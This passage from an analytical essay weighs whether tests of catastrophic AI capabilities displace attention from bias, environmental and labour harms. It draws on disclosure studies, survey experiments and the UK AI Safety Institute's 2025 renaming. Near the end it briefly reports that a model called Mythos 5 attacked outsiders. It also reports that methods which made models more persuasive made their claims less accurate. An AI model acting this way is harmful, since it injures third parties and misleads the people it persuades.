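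This is a serious gap, and more capability tests of the same kind would not fill it. But the case for the danger itself relies on forecasts about incentives, much like the arguments that preceded the tests. A sceptic who wanted observations in 2023 could reasonably ask for them here too, such as figures on which decisions organisations have delegated and how often people reverse those decisions. A gradual process at least leaves time to collect such figures.

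The people who proposed the tests have therefore conceded most of this objection. When a company or government treats a good result as a general assurance of safety, the objection becomes a criticism of how people use the tests. Shevlane and colleagues also warned against this, listing too much trust in evaluations as one of the method's limitations.

### What developers report

The complaint that concern about catastrophe draws attention and money away from existing harms requires evidence of a trade-off. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between real-world consequences and speculative risks, and reviews documented harms to fill it. This review can show that the harms deserve attention, but it can't show that they lack attention because of concern about catastrophe.

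Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the largest count of what developers and outsiders report, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources from after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for its detail on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant the source reported nothing on the subject, and 3 meant it gave enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

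Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of the difference comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They searched for outside work on each of the seven subjects, so they mostly found papers written about those subjects, whereas a developer's report had to cover everything about a model. The developers' low score is still informative. Only about 8% of their reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders can't easily supply this information because the companies hold it.

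Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Their averages for models released in selected quarters show that the decline was uneven.

| Quarter of release | Models | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| January to March 2023 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| July to September 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| July to September 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
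| April to June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| July to September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 |

The study can't directly show whether tests for catastrophic risks pushed the other subjects out. Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations by AISI, METR and similar groups as outside their scope, so they did not measure the work that is supposed to have taken over.

The timing gives the idea only mixed support. Reuel and colleagues find a significant decline in environmental reporting after the third quarter of 2023, about when Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy. But the average had already fallen from 2.25 to 0.50 by then. Reporting on bias fell later, then recovered in the last quarter. Some quarters also include as few as four models, so one company's release could move the averages a lot.

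Comparing companies shows no obvious trade-off either. Ho and Berg found published biology tests from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic but none from Mistral or DeepSeek. If such tests crowded out work on social impacts, the first three should score lower on those impacts. Google averaged 1.30 across the seven subjects, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, compared with 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.32 for Mistral. Five companies are too few to prove anything, and the largest ones can afford more of both kinds of work.

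Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, who gave other reasons for the gaps. One said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies keep quiet about their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content was covered best, and interviewees attributed this partly to fear of embarrassment. One said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulation.

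These answers point to commercial and political incentives more than to a preoccupation with catastrophe. If that is right, a law might make companies publish their energy use, but cancelling every biology test would not. Reuel and colleagues therefore recommend compulsory disclosure and better support for independent evaluators. Many people who test for dangerous capabilities also want both, so the two groups could campaign together.

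### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three survey experiments to test whether such narratives distract people from present harms. They recruited 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some read five news headlines with short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

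Participants then rated the chance that AI would cause various outcomes, its ability to cause them, and how serious they would be. The headlines about existential risk raised their belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction idea were right, these headlines should also have lowered their ratings of immediate harms.

| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
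|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2024 | AI's ability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| 2, May 2024 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2, May 2024 | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3, June 2024 | AI's ability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3, June 2024 | AI's ability to cause them | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3, June 2024 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
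| 3, June 2024 | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted here because Hoes and Gilardi made many comparisons. Only one of the seven results is negative. Its p-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the result did not appear again in the larger third study. Whatever they had read, participants in that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

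This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, in which people who read about doomsday stop caring about bias. It is much weaker evidence about governments. The participants read a few headlines once and rated each danger separately, so they could rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with a fixed budget or a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

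Some attempts to show distraction at that level also leave out steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment, which drew attention away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT brought in the investment and faster development then made more people worry about existential risk. It also asks whether more investment would necessarily distract anyone from present harms.

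The paper accepts that talk of existential risk could distract people if it was very abstract, dealt only with systems that don't exist yet and explicitly played down current harms. Dangerous-capability tests concern existing models and produce fairly concrete results, so in that respect they are less likely to distract people than the arguments they were meant to supplement.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks and the connections between them. This is a fair answer to the Nature editorial, but it doesn't help anyone divide a limited budget. To show that one programme displaced another, researchers would need figures on money or staff from before and after a decision, and neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Reuel and colleagues collected any.

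### AISI drops bias from its remit

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) publicly narrowed its remit. When Rishi Sunak set it up in 2023, he said its work would cover social harms, such as bias and misinformation, as well as "the most extreme risks of all". On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking and crime.

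Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If so, AISI lost little actual work on bias when it dropped its promise to cover the subject. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that its remit until then had included the wider effects of AI on society.

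Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that the AI Safety Institute's rebrand could leave a range of harms unaddressed. He mentioned scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such problems could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), the government replied that its first job was to keep citizens safe.

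The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, raised a different concern in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (Khlaaf, 2025), which did not mention bias. Khlaaf was worried about AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, because AI companies were starting to sell their models for military use. These models can be hacked and can leak sensitive training data, and she feared that superficial checks would give them "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted rigorous evaluation that was insulated from industry partnerships, but Kyle's department had announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as AISI's new name.

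Khlaaf is therefore arguing for better security tests. This argument is closer to the complaints about validity and independence than to Birtwistle's complaint about what the institute should study.

The new remit covered present dangers as well as future ones. Kyle set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse that already hurts people, including fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The remit favoured crime and security over discrimination, which looks more like a political choice than a result of worry about extinction. The change came in the same week that Britain and the United States refused to sign a statement on inclusive AI in Paris, and Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) interprets it as part of a move towards American priorities.

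Capability tests may still have helped Kyle to justify the choice. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee that there had been "a clear upward trend" over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. Evaluators can show a trend for hacking because they have run comparable tests on successive models. Discrimination depends much more on where people use a system, so evaluators have no equally simple trend to show a minister. Critics are right to worry that the most easily measured risks will get the most attention, even when everyone involved knows that others matter.

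The same letter said that the new focus matched what the public expected of such an institute. The public may expect that of a body with "security" in its name, but Hoes and Gilardi's participants saw AI's immediate harms as more likely than its existential ones.

AISI still studies more than security risks, unless security includes almost everything. Opinio Juris writes that AISI and its American counterpart now focus only on those risks, but Kyle wrote in his letter that future dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from criminals who use them, and AISI studied a danger of the first kind when it investigated why Mythos 5 attacked outsiders. AISI has also kept studying persuasion. In 2025 its researchers and academic colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, for which nearly 77,000 people took part in experiments with 19 language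 models on political issues. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

That study measured what happened to people as well as what a model could write, as Weidinger and colleagues had recommended. It bears on misinformation, one of the social harms Sunak had named. Some of the work may have begun before the renaming, but AISI did not drop it afterwards.

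Bias is the clearer loss. Kyle told the committee that his department was dealing with it through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI systems. This division of labour is sensible if the other programmes have enough money and expertise, since a team good at simulating cyberattacks has no special skill in employment discrimination. But AISI can test the leading models before release, and a grant scheme does not automatically get the same access. Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address these risks meaningfully, and the existence of a programme does not show that it has one.
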